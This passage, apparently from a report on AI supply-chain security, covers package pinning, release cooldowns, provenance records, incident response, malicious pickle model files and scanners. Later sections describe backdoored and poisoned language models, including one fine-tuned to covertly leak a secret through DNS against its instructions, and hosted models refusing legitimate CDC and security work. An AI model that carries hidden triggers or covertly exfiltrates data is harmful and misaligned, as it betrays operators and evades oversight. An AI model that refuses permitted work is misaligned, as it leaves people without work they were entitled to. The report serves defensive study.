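litellm==1.106.2 --hash=sha256:7c1e...09fb
```

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends running pip with its `--require-hashes` option. pip then stops if a file's hash differs from the recorded one, or if any package, including a transitive dependency, has no recorded hash. Many developers generate their requirements list with `pip freeze`, which records names and versions but no hashes. Tools such as uv can write a lock file that includes them.

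Hashes help when the right name leads to the wrong file. That happened with PyTorch's torchtriton dependency in 2022, and a project with the genuine file's hash in its lock file would have rejected the substitute. Container images and build tools also need to be pinned by hash because their tags can move. During the October attack on LiteLLM, four image tags, including "latest", pointed to an infected image. An image's digest is a hash of its contents, so nobody can point it at a different image. PyPI recommends pinning tools in a build pipeline to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the source code.

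Add-ons for AI agents can have the same weakness. One kind, called a skill, is a set of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script depended on a package without fixing its version. If someone later publishes a malicious version of that package, the script downloads it on the next run, even though the skill's own files haven't changed. A reviewer could not have caught the malicious code because it did not exist at the time of the review.

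Pinning preserves whatever the lock file recorded. If a developer created the lock file while LiteLLM 1.107.0 was the newest version, the lock file contains the malicious package's hash, and the package will pass pip's hash check. Pinned software also gets no security fixes until somebody changes the pin, so the operator must still decide when a new release is safe to install.

### Waiting before taking a new release

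Suppose a build runs once a day at a random time and always fetches the newest version. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 104 minutes and a day has 1,440, so the chance of catching it is 104/1,440, or about 7 per cent. The chance rises with the time the release is available and with the number of builds:

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | Daily build | Build every six hours | Hourly build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
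| Microsoft agent-framework 1.26.2 | about 8 minutes | 0.6% | 2% | 13% |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 104 minutes | 7% | 29% | Certain |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 152 minutes | 11% | 42% | Certain |

An organisation running ten builds a day at independent random times would have had about a 53 per cent chance of fetching 1.107.0 at least once. Real builds do not run at random times. A build at 02:00 UTC would have missed the release, while one in the early afternoon in Paris would have fetched it.

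If the package manager ignores anything published in the last three days, every figure in the table falls to zero. Version 1.107.0 had been gone for almost three days by the time it would have been old enough to install. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company whose service holds back new PyPI releases for three days, reported no victims among its users in October, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*.

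The setting takes one line in either of the main Python tools:

```
# pip 26.1 or later, in pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D

# uv, in uv.toml
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

npm has had an equivalent since version 11.10.0 in February 2026, according to Willison. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, has offered one since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that use the bot and found 135 that had adopted a wait by the end of April 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the general delays still in force were seven days. The researchers excluded one more project that had misspelt the setting's name, so that its four-day wait delayed nothing. A team can test its own setting by trying to install something published that morning.

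Waiting to install an update helps only if someone finds the malicious code during the wait. In 2024 a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a wait of three or even seven days would have ended long before anyone found it. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the backdoor to a long campaign to win the trust of the project's maintainer. An attacker that patient can also stay quiet after the release. The thieves who hijacked LiteLLM, by contrast, wanted to steal credentials from as many machines as possible, which is hard to do quietly. A short wait therefore protects well against a hijacked account but poorly against a trusted insider.

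Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to update depend on other people getting hacked first. This fits the March attack on LiteLLM, which was discovered when a user's computer ran out of memory. It fits the October attack less well, because several security firms that watch the registries spotted the release within six minutes, and their scanners would still run if everyone waited.

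The registry can also delay a release. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer who stages an npm package (uploads it without releasing it) can approve the release only after a malware scan finishes. The scan protects everyone who installs the package, whatever their own settings, but it would probably miss something as carefully hidden as the xz backdoor.

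Waiting also delays fixes. The February flaw in vLLM let strangers run commands on servers with a video model, and a three-day wait would have left those servers open for that much longer. Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip the wait by default for security updates. A person can do the same by setting the wait to zero for one command and naming the exact fixed version. In pip, that setting applies to the whole command, so any new dependency that comes with the fix also skips the wait. uv can make the exception for a single package, which is safer.

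An attacker who controls a project can call a malicious version an urgent fix in the release notes. Before making an exception, someone should confirm that the claimed flaw is listed in a source the project does not control, such as the National Vulnerability Database, and check that the version number matches.

### An internal mirror

Pins and waits depend on the settings of every project and every developer's computer. An internal mirror puts the decision in one place, because it holds only the copies that the organisation has approved. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing from an internal mirror instead of the public index. The mirror has to be the only source of packages. If it forwards requests for unknown packages to PyPI, or if computers can reach PyPI directly,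 a mistyped name will still be looked up there.

AI coding agents make this more pressing. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Usually nobody reviews the packages first. If an agent can reach only the mirror, it can install only packages that somebody has approved.

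The person approving a package can compare it with the project's public source code. GMO Flatt Security did this with LiteLLM 1.107.0 and found three files in the package that were not in the source on GitHub. The method suits packages of plain Python code. Compiled libraries are seldom as easy to match to their source, and the comparison won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker has put into the source itself.

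If a malicious file gets into the mirror, somebody has to delete it there and from any caches. But the mirror's log shows which computers downloaded each version, and responders need that information first after an attack.

### How a provenance record works

A hash identifies a file without showing where it came from. A provenance record fills that gap with a signed statement of which source code and which build pipeline produced the file. On npm, the process runs as follows:

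1. The maintainer tells npm which code repository and which workflow file (the script for the build pipeline) may publish the package.
2. When the pipeline runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token containing the names of the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, the pipeline receives a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
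4. The pipeline builds the package and signs a statement with the package's name and version, the file's hash, the source repository and the build instructions. A public log keeps a copy.
5. Anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash, compare it with the statement and check the signature.

The first three steps make up trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025 (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). The provenance record is older, and GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes it. PyPI has its own versions of trusted publishing and the provenance record.

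A provenance record exposes a file that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* describes an attack on a Microsoft package that had no provenance record for any release. The attacker could build a malicious version on any computer and upload it with a stolen token, and it looked the same as a genuine release on PyPI's page. A missing record is a warning sign only if earlier releases had one, though, because npm creates none for packages built from private repositories.

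### Valid records on malicious releases

On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a data-caching library with about 127 million downloads a week. The intruder added malicious code to the project's repository and started its own release process. The malware was a self-spreading worm that reached more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. The poisoned keyv releases had valid provenance records, which were accurate because the project's pipeline had built the files from the project's repository.

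The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September to dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI models to other software. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The intruder had changed three lines so that any addition to the main branch started a release, and needed another 14 minutes to make the pipeline publish unattended. CloudSEK therefore advises projects to set an alert for changes to their release triggers.

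In the October attack on LiteLLM, the record named the wrong repository, the look-alike Berri-AI, so a program that compares the source with a stored value would have rejected the file. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that the attacker first tried and failed to get the change through normal review, then used the organisation owner's token to switch the restrictions off. GitHub usually asks for a second login factor before sensitive changes, but not for that token. They add that the token could also have removed the office-laptop rule for approvals. Project owners should therefore guard owner accounts more closely than the pipeline.

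Trusted publishing has also had weaknesses. By default, npm checks the repository and the name of the workflow file but not the branch, a parallel copy of the code where developers try out changes. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes an attacker who created a temporary branch, added a workflow file with the expected name and published from there with a valid record. Maintainers can prevent this with a stricter setting.

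Bloom Security reported another weakness in October 2026. npm identified trusted repositories by name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, its old name could become free, and whoever registered that name could publish the package without stealing anything. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had more than a million downloads a month, and tested the attack on a package of its own. The record of such a release would have been valid and would have contained the name npm expected.

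GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. Unused publishing settings now expire after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement doesn't specify whether this covers projects that had already published under the old rules, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw, according to Help Net Security. Maintainers should run `npm trust list` and confirm that every repository listed is still theirs, because the people who install the package can't check this themselves.

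### Limiting what a malicious package can steal

Outbound filtering, which blocks every connection except those on an approved list, works even after the malicious code has run. The malware in both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen data to addresses that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person reading a network log might have thought they were legitimate, but neither would have been on an approved list. Blocking only known bad addresses is much weaker. The Tensorlake malware, for example, could look up a new server address on the Ethereum blockchain, so its operators could switch servers without publishing a new package.

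The keyv worm got around filters differently, by uploading stolen data to a public GitHub repository. Many build machines need GitHub to fetch source code, and a filter that allows the whole site also allows these uploads. An organisation can keep its own copy of the code it needs and remove GitHub from the list of allowed sites, but it then has to maintain one more service.

Paulsen also advises running builds on machines that the organisation deletes after each job, with credentials that expire within an hour. Deleting the machine removes any backdoor left on it. In October the thief was testing stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after the first theft, by which time hour-long keys would have expired.

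Short-lived credentials give less protection against an attacker who acts immediately. The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) reports that npm's new login tokens typically last two hours, while uploading malware takes minutes. A build machine may also be able to request new credentials at any time. The malware in Microsoft's package tried this, though the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any cloud service had issued a token. Only the jobs that need to request credentials should therefore have permission to do so. The keyv worm spread because build machines that installed other people's packages also held tokens for publishing their owners' packages. Separating those two jobs would have stopped the spread.

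### Finding and isolating affected machines

The search for a poisoned package should begin with records, because starting Python on a suspect machine to look for the package can start the malware. Lock files, build logs and the mirror's download log show who fetched the bad version. After the March attack, LiteLLM published scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the bad version. Containers are harder to trace, because a settings file that lists the image as "latest" does not show which image ran. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* recommends comparing the start-up history with the image's exact identifier. A machine without the malware's known files may still be compromised, as LiteLLM warned in October.

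After the Microsoft attack, StepSecurity advised isolating affected machines before running Python or pip again. Cutting the network connection stops further theft and keeps the attacker from sending new commands, but it does not recover anything already stolen.

The next step is to rebuild the affected system. LiteLLM's October instructions explain how to delete the malicious files and stop the background process, but recommend creating a new environment instead. This is safer because the malware could download more code. The new system should be built from a clean base image and a lock file that predates the attack, and should not reuse any passwords or keys from the old one.

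### Revoking credentials

Rebuilding the machine does not cancel a stolen key, so the organisation also has to revoke every credential the machine could read. Creating a new key is not enough if the old one still works, as LiteLLM's leaked master key did. The simplest check is to try the old key afterwards and confirm that the service rejects it.

A cloud service may have issued the machine a temporary identity token that is not stored on it, and changing the stored passwords does not cancel a token already in use. StepSecurity advises reviewing which machines and pipelines may request such tokens and what each identity is allowed to do. In October LiteLLM went further and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident was unaffected, then began revoking the tokens for all its internal systems and suppliers.

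With ordinary credential-stealing malware, revocation should start as soon as anyone learns of the infection, even while others are still looking for infected machines. That is dangerous with the Tensorlake malware, which monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen. Under certain circumstances, revoking a token could trigger code that wiped the user's home directory, where their personal files are kept. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's summary of the research, therefore tells victims to remove whatever keeps the malware running before they revoke anything.

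This gives the thief more time with a working token, so the delay should be as short as possible. Shutting the machine down can shorten it, because a computer that is off cannot delete its own files. Staff can then revoke the tokens at once from another computer and copy the disk later without booting from it. However, shutting down erases anything held only in memory, including evidence of what the malware did. Until someone has examined the malware, responders who don't know which one they have should assume that it reacts to revocation.

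### Checking what the machine could reach

The last step is to check how the thief used the credentials. Cloud and GitHub logs may show new users, new keys, unfamiliar logins or unexpected charges for AI models. An organisation that publishes packages should also look for releases it did not make, because the Shai-Hulud worm republishes its victims' packages with malware inside. Logs can be incomplete, as when the LiteLLM attacker deleted the records of the malicious release.

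A poisoned package would most likely reach the hypothetical transport authority through the contractor who maintains its report-search tool. The contract should require a lock file with hashes for every version, a three-day wait for new releases with written exceptions, and notice within hours if a poisoned package turns up. The authority would then have to check for stolen data as well as stolen passwords. Unless the filter or the logs show that nothing left the server, it should assume that someone has copied the incident reports, including the names in them, and find out whom it must notify.

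## Models as dependencies: malicious files and hidden behaviour

The hypothetical transport authority downloaded its language model free from a public site, much as a developer installs a package. Like a package, the model's file may contain malicious code, which runs on the server as soon as a program opens the file. A model can also be harmful in a way that an ordinary package can't, because someone may have trained it to misbehave in certain circumstances, even if its file is safe to open. Scanners find much of the malicious code, but they can't find the trained behaviour, because it exists only as numbers among the model's other weights.

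### How opening a model can run code

Python's pickle module saves a program's objects to a file and restores them later. PyTorch adopted it for models, so a model in the traditional PyTorch format is a pickle inside a ZIP file. A pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved objects. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), two kinds of instruction matter for security. One imports a function by name, and the other calls it with whatever arguments the file supplies.

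A legitimate model file uses these instructions to call, for instance, a PyTorch function that turns stored numbers back into a table of weights. But pickle will import nearly any function on the computer, including the one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore put a command in the file that runs while the model is loading, before anyone has used it. Public warnings about this go back to at least 2011.

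Hugging Face released a safer format called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a short description of how to arrange them, but no instructions for the program that opens it to carry out. GGUF, another common format for language models, also stores weights without instructions.

Pickle is still widespread. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories (folders that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Most downloads from these pickle-containing repositories came from those that also offered safetensors. Publishers often keep the pickle copy for older software, and a program may open it unless someone deletes it or tells the program which format to use.

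Video-analysis models often come in formats between these two, such as ONNX or TensorFlow's SavedModel, which store the model's calculation as a network of operations. A few of the permitted operations can read files or contact other computers. Researchers have shown that attacks using these operations are possible, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real ones.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against malicious code shipped with the weights. Some models have unusual designs that the standard libraries can't run, so their publishers include Python files that define the missing parts. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes those files with all the user's permissions if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.

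*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code of this kind in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the models with such code generate text, so someone choosing a language model is more likely to encounter it than the overall figure suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, includes such code.

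Model scanners mostly check model files and skip the Python files next to them. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. A general-purpose code checker found weaknesses in 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of the findings were minor style issues. In practice, a person has to read the code and reread it when the publisher changes it.

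### A search of 145,000 models

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of how common malicious model files are. Its tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a separate process, records every request the process makes to the operating system, and works out which ones the model caused. It raises an alarm only if it observes harm, such as the model reading a private key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address.

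Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 to Hugging Face and two similar sites, ModelScope and Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, about 0.03 per cent, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real malware. The others probably include many tests and demonstrations, which researchers often upload to see whether scanners react.

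One of the two was disguised as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and gave the attacker a command line on any computer that loaded it. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's own scanners detected it. The model it imitated needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, so checking its size would have exposed it. The other, disguised as an adapter, collected details of the computer, including environment variables, and sent them to outside servers.

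The figure of 41 is a minimum. To see what ModelShield missed, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, and ModelShield had found five of them. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true total would be about 65, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate. A later scan of about 224,000 Hugging Face models had found 105 more malicious ones by mid-August, a similar rate, again with two cases of real malware.

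Together, the two scans found real malware in about one model in 90,000. That is the risk of picking an upload at random, but a careful operator looks for a particular well-known model. Three of the four malware samples were disguised as one, so the practical danger is choosing an imitation by mistake.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and their errors

Ali and Case also measured how many of the 41 models the existing scanners would have caught. They tested the same tools on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled, so the results can be set side by side:

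| Tool | Caught of 84 malicious test models | Wrongly flagged or blocked of 252 harmless ones | Caught of the 41 from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41, by definition |

ModelScan and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, did well on the test collection but much worse on files people had uploaded. Both rely mainly on lists of dangerous functions, and the uploaded files called functions not on the lists or used compression the scanners couldn't open. Fickling's strange result on the test collection occurred because it couldn't read PyTorch's ZIP files. ModelAudit's three misses were all files that made it hang forever. An operator should treat a scan that never finishes as a failed scan.

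ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 test models, but 23 of those ran without doing anything harmful, and most of the 23 just printed a message. Others were broken, or needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. The models that needed a different setup show the real weakness of any tool that watches a model run. It detects only what happens during the test, so it will also miss malicious code that waits for a certain date or input.

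PickleBall instead tries to make pickle files safe to open. It reads the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library needs, and blocks all others. It blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones (20 per cent).

PyTorch has its own restricted loader, which has been the default since version 2.6 and permits only a short, fixed list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 15 per cent contained a model that this loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns the restriction off because its models need functions that are not on the list. One Flair model with more than a million downloads triggers a warning on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's instructions and then the library's source code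 to establish that it is harmless.

Few users will do that work. A person who has seen several false alarms, or who can't load a model that colleagues are waiting for, is likely to switch the protection off. The restricted loader can also be bypassed, as Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) showed in *ShadowPickle* by getting malicious test files past it. Refusing pickle altogether is simpler for an operator who has a choice of models.

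### What a flagged model is

Hugging Face shows the results of several scanners next to each model, and Protect AI, one of the companies that provide the scanners, publishes its findings in a database. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that the database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1 per cent) in at least one project. These names appeared in more than 21,000 places across about 5,000 projects.

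A flag in these counts usually means that a scanner found something in the file that could run code, which is also true of many harmless pickle files. When Ali and Case ran the four older scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed only eight of those as malicious. One of those scanners, ModelScan, is the open-source version of the one behind Protect AI's database. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own software tests. The flagged models also include Ultralytics' YOLO11, which other people have used as the base for at least 100 models.

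A reference in a project's code also does not prove that anyone loads the model, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. They report no attack that used any of these references. They measured how many projects would be exposed if a flagged file turned out to be malicious, or if an attacker replaced it with a malicious one.

Their analysis of how projects load models is more worrying. They extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files in 817 projects, and none of the patterns checked a hash, a signature or any other evidence of where the model came from. Any conditions in the code served practical purposes, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the disk.

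Nguyen and colleagues also counted 533 places where a program could load, without protection, a file flagged for unsafe pickle code. That figure is probably too high for up-to-date systems, because it includes PyTorch calls that don't mention the restricted loader, which current versions use by default. In 48 places the programmer had deliberately allowed the repository's own code to run.

Old file formats also pass from a model to the versions fine-tuned from it. A popular classifier that labels text as positive or negative was flagged for its pickle file. Other people have published 24 models fine-tuned from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

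### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Converting a model to safetensors removes any code from the file but doesn't change the model's behaviour. A backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger, which could be an odd phrase, a pattern in an image or a date. The attacker creates the backdoor by training the model mostly on ordinary examples with correct answers, plus a few that pair the trigger with the response the attacker wants. Training adjusts the weights until the model fits both.

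Afterwards there is no line of code to find, because the response to the trigger comes from the same billions of numbers that produce every other answer. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a model that works. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is even slightly unusual. A three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 125 trillion possibilities, and a machine trying a thousand every second would need almost 4,000 years to test them all.

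An attacker who can't touch the model itself may still be able to plant text where the model's developer will collect it, which is called data poisoning. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford reported that as few as 250 malicious documents created a backdoor both in a model with 600 million weights and in one with 13 billion, although the larger model had learned from more than 20 times as much data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises the result. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

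The poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the larger model's training data, according to The Decoder. The clean text didn't dilute the poison's effect, probably because the trigger hardly ever appears there, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it.

The study has clear limits. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as "low-stakes". A backdoor that leaks documents or writes subtly flawed code might need far more examples. The team tested nothing larger than 13 billion weights, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into a developer's training data. The safety training that developers ordinarily give a model before release also removed much of the effect, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic-Led Study Finds About 250 Poisoned Documents Can Backdoor LLMs*.

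Safety training does not always remove backdoors. In a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors triggered by cues such as a particular year, and the backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. A backdoor can also be added after the developer's safety training, by someone who downloads the finished model, fine-tunes it on data they choose and publishes the result under a similar name.

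Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) demonstrated this kind of attack in October in *Model-as-a-Trojan*. They fine-tuned an open-weight language model to behave normally in ordinary chat but covertly send out a secret from its surroundings when it had access to a command line. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer, and they stored the model as safetensors, so the file was safe to open. The model leaked the secret in all 20 trials in which its instructions explicitly forbade this. Both researchers work for JFrog, which sells supply-chain security, but they measured the leak by recovering the secret at the receiving end, which is strong evidence that it happened.

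Attackers have put malicious model files on public sites, including four malware samples that Ali and Case found. By contrast, the earlier backdoors hidden in model weights that Haryati and Zychlinski review all come from laboratory studies or published demonstrations, and none involved a real victim. A working backdoor would be hard to notice, though, so there may be undiscovered cases.

### Tampering around the weights

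An attacker can also change how a system behaves without altering the model. Between the user and the model, a program often called a wrapper turns each question into a prompt and formats the answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tampered with the wrapper and its settings file so that the two together altered the model's answers. They tried this with 15 models without changing any of their weights.

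On the five models studied most closely, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of answers. The models' scores on most standard tests stayed almost the same, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The changes were deliberately harmless, such as an inserted banner or disclaimer. An attempt to reorder recommendations worked only 17 per cent of the time, mainly because few answers contained a list to reorder.

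An attacker can also tamper with the runtime, the software that performs the model's calculations. In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), You, Zheng and colleagues replaced the source of random numbers that an image generator starts from. When the user typed the prompt they had prepared for, the generator produced their chosen image in 100 out of 100 trials. The model file was identical to the official release, so its hash would have matched.

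The software that trains a model is exposed in the same way. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a malicious add-on to the training software strengthened the effect of poisoned data. A single poisoned image, which would otherwise have almost no effect, was then enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 97 per cent of the time on three standard image collections. Five malware scanners did not flag the add-on. An operator that only runs finished models doesn't face this risk directly, but the company that trains its video-analysis model does.

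In all three experiments, the attacker first has to get the altered software onto the victim's machine, for instance through a poisoned package, so the package controls that protect passwords also protect the model's behaviour.

### Checking a model before use

The authority can decide whether to accept a model by running a series of checks, starting with the easiest. It should first check the source by taking the model from the original publisher's account and comparing the name letter by letter, because an attacker can copy a well-known model, alter it and publish the result as an improved version. If the model is too large for its GPUs, the authority can compress the original itself instead of downloading a version from an unknown party. It should also check that the file sizes are plausible.

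Requesting a model by name from Hugging Face normally fetches the publisher's current version, so Hugging Face recommends pinning an exact revision of the repository. Pinning helps if someone later takes over the publisher's account, but not if the account was already compromised when the authority chose the revision.

Next, the authority should compare the hash of every file in the folder, including the settings and prompt templates, with the publisher's. A hash that appears only on the download page is weak evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too. A second copy from another source, or one a colleague downloaded months earlier, is a better comparison.

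A signature ties the files to a person or organisation. The publisher lists all the files and their hashes and signs the list with a private key. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The signature must come from the identity the user expects, because anyone can sign a file with their own key.

Arif and colleagues show why the list has to be complete. When the signature covered the model but not the wrapper and its settings, their attack still succeeded in 75 to 82 per cent of cases, but signing the whole bundle blocked it. Even a complete signature doesn't reveal what the publisher put into the model. If the publisher doesn't sign its models, the authority can sign its own approved copy, so that it can at least detect later changes.

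Next, the authority can accept safetensors or GGUF files, delete any pickle copy from the folder, and leave `trust_remote_code` off. If a model needs custom code, someone has to read it and keep that exact version. If a model exists only as a pickle, the authority can convert it, but converting it means opening the pickle, so the authority should do this on a machine it can erase afterwards. Its video-analysis vendor should state which format it uses and whether the model contains any operations that access files or the network.

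Even a model in a safe file format should first run on a separate computer that has no network connection and no real passwords, while a monitoring program records which files and addresses the model tries to reach. The test should include using the model as well as loading it, because of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 22 acted while loading and 19 only once in use. The test machine also needs the same operating system and packages as the real one, or malicious code that depends on them may not start.

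Tests of the model's behaviour have to resemble its real use. Haryati and Zychlinski's model would have passed any test in a plain chat window, because it misbehaved only when it had a tool to use. The authority should therefore test the language model inside the finished search tool, with the instructions and access it will have in use. It can repeat some tests with the clock set to later dates. It can also leave a false password where the model can find it and check whether the password appears in network traffic. If the model is a modified version of another, asking both the same questions will show where they differ. Some differences are normal, so a person has to review them.

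Limits on the model's access matter most, because they still work if every earlier check has missed something. The search tool only needs to read the index of incident reports and display an answer. It doesn't need a command line, and its settings should contain no keys to anything else. If a filter controls its outgoing connections, the filter should also cover DNS lookups, since the secret in Haryati and Zychlinski's experiment leaked through them. Restricting lookups to an approved list of names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups revealed the attempt.

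### What remains unchecked

Even after these checks, the authority doesn't know what was in the language model's training data, or whether an untested phrase would change the model's answers. It also has to repeat the checks for every new version. If the tool can only read reports and show text, the remaining danger is a wrong or incomplete answer, which staff can catch by opening the original reports when something important depends on the answer.

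The video-analysis model is harder to contain. Its most harmful failure would be to raise no alarm when a person is on the tracks, and it needs no tools for that. A backdoor could make it ignore anyone who wears a certain pattern, and accuracy tests on ordinary video would not reveal this. The authority may not be able to compare the model with an original, since the vendor trained it and may supply only a finished product. The authority can ask the vendor how it controls its training data and training software, and can test the model on staged recordings. It should also keep a second means of detection that doesn't depend on the same model, such as track sensors or staff who watch the screens.

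## What a supplier can still do after delivery

The checks on packages and models take place before anyone relies on a part, but many suppliers keep some power over it after the customer has paid. They may be able to update it, read the data that passes through it, change its behaviour, refuse particular requests or switch it off. These powers depend mostly on where the part runs.

### Three arrangements compared

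A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the customer sends it questions over the internet. A cloud-managed camera is in the customer's building, but its accounts, settings and often its recordings go through the maker's servers. A model copied onto the customer's own machines needs nothing further from its publisher. Details vary by product, but the usual position is this:

| The supplier's power | Hosted model | Cloud-managed cameras | Model on the customer's machines |
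|---|---|---|---|
| Update it | Yes, at any time | Yes, by sending new firmware | No, the customer replaces the file |
| Read the data | Yes, unless the design prevents it | Whatever reaches the cloud unencrypted | No |
| Change its behaviour | Yes, with a new model, hidden instructions or filters | Yes, through firmware or settings | Only in a later version |
| Refuse requests | Yes, through training, filters or a closed account | Yes, by withholding features | Only as the model's training dictates |
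| Switch it off | Yes | At least the cloud functions | No |

The last column covers only the weights. The program that runs the model may still contact its own maker, for example to check a licence, so the operator has to examine that program separately.

Suppliers often have good reasons for keeping these powers. A camera maker can repair a flaw in every camera overnight, and a model company can block someone who is using its model for fraud. But filters meant to stop misuse sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face reported that hosted models had refused to help with its security work, so it had turned to an open-weight model on its own machines. A local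 model may refuse too, but its operator can replace it or fine-tune it without asking anyone.

### The dispute over Claude in US military systems

A court dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has tested the limits of these powers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out much of the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

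The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove its limits on use and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military, and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

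That day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two laws.

A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's conduct, writing that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operational decisions, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

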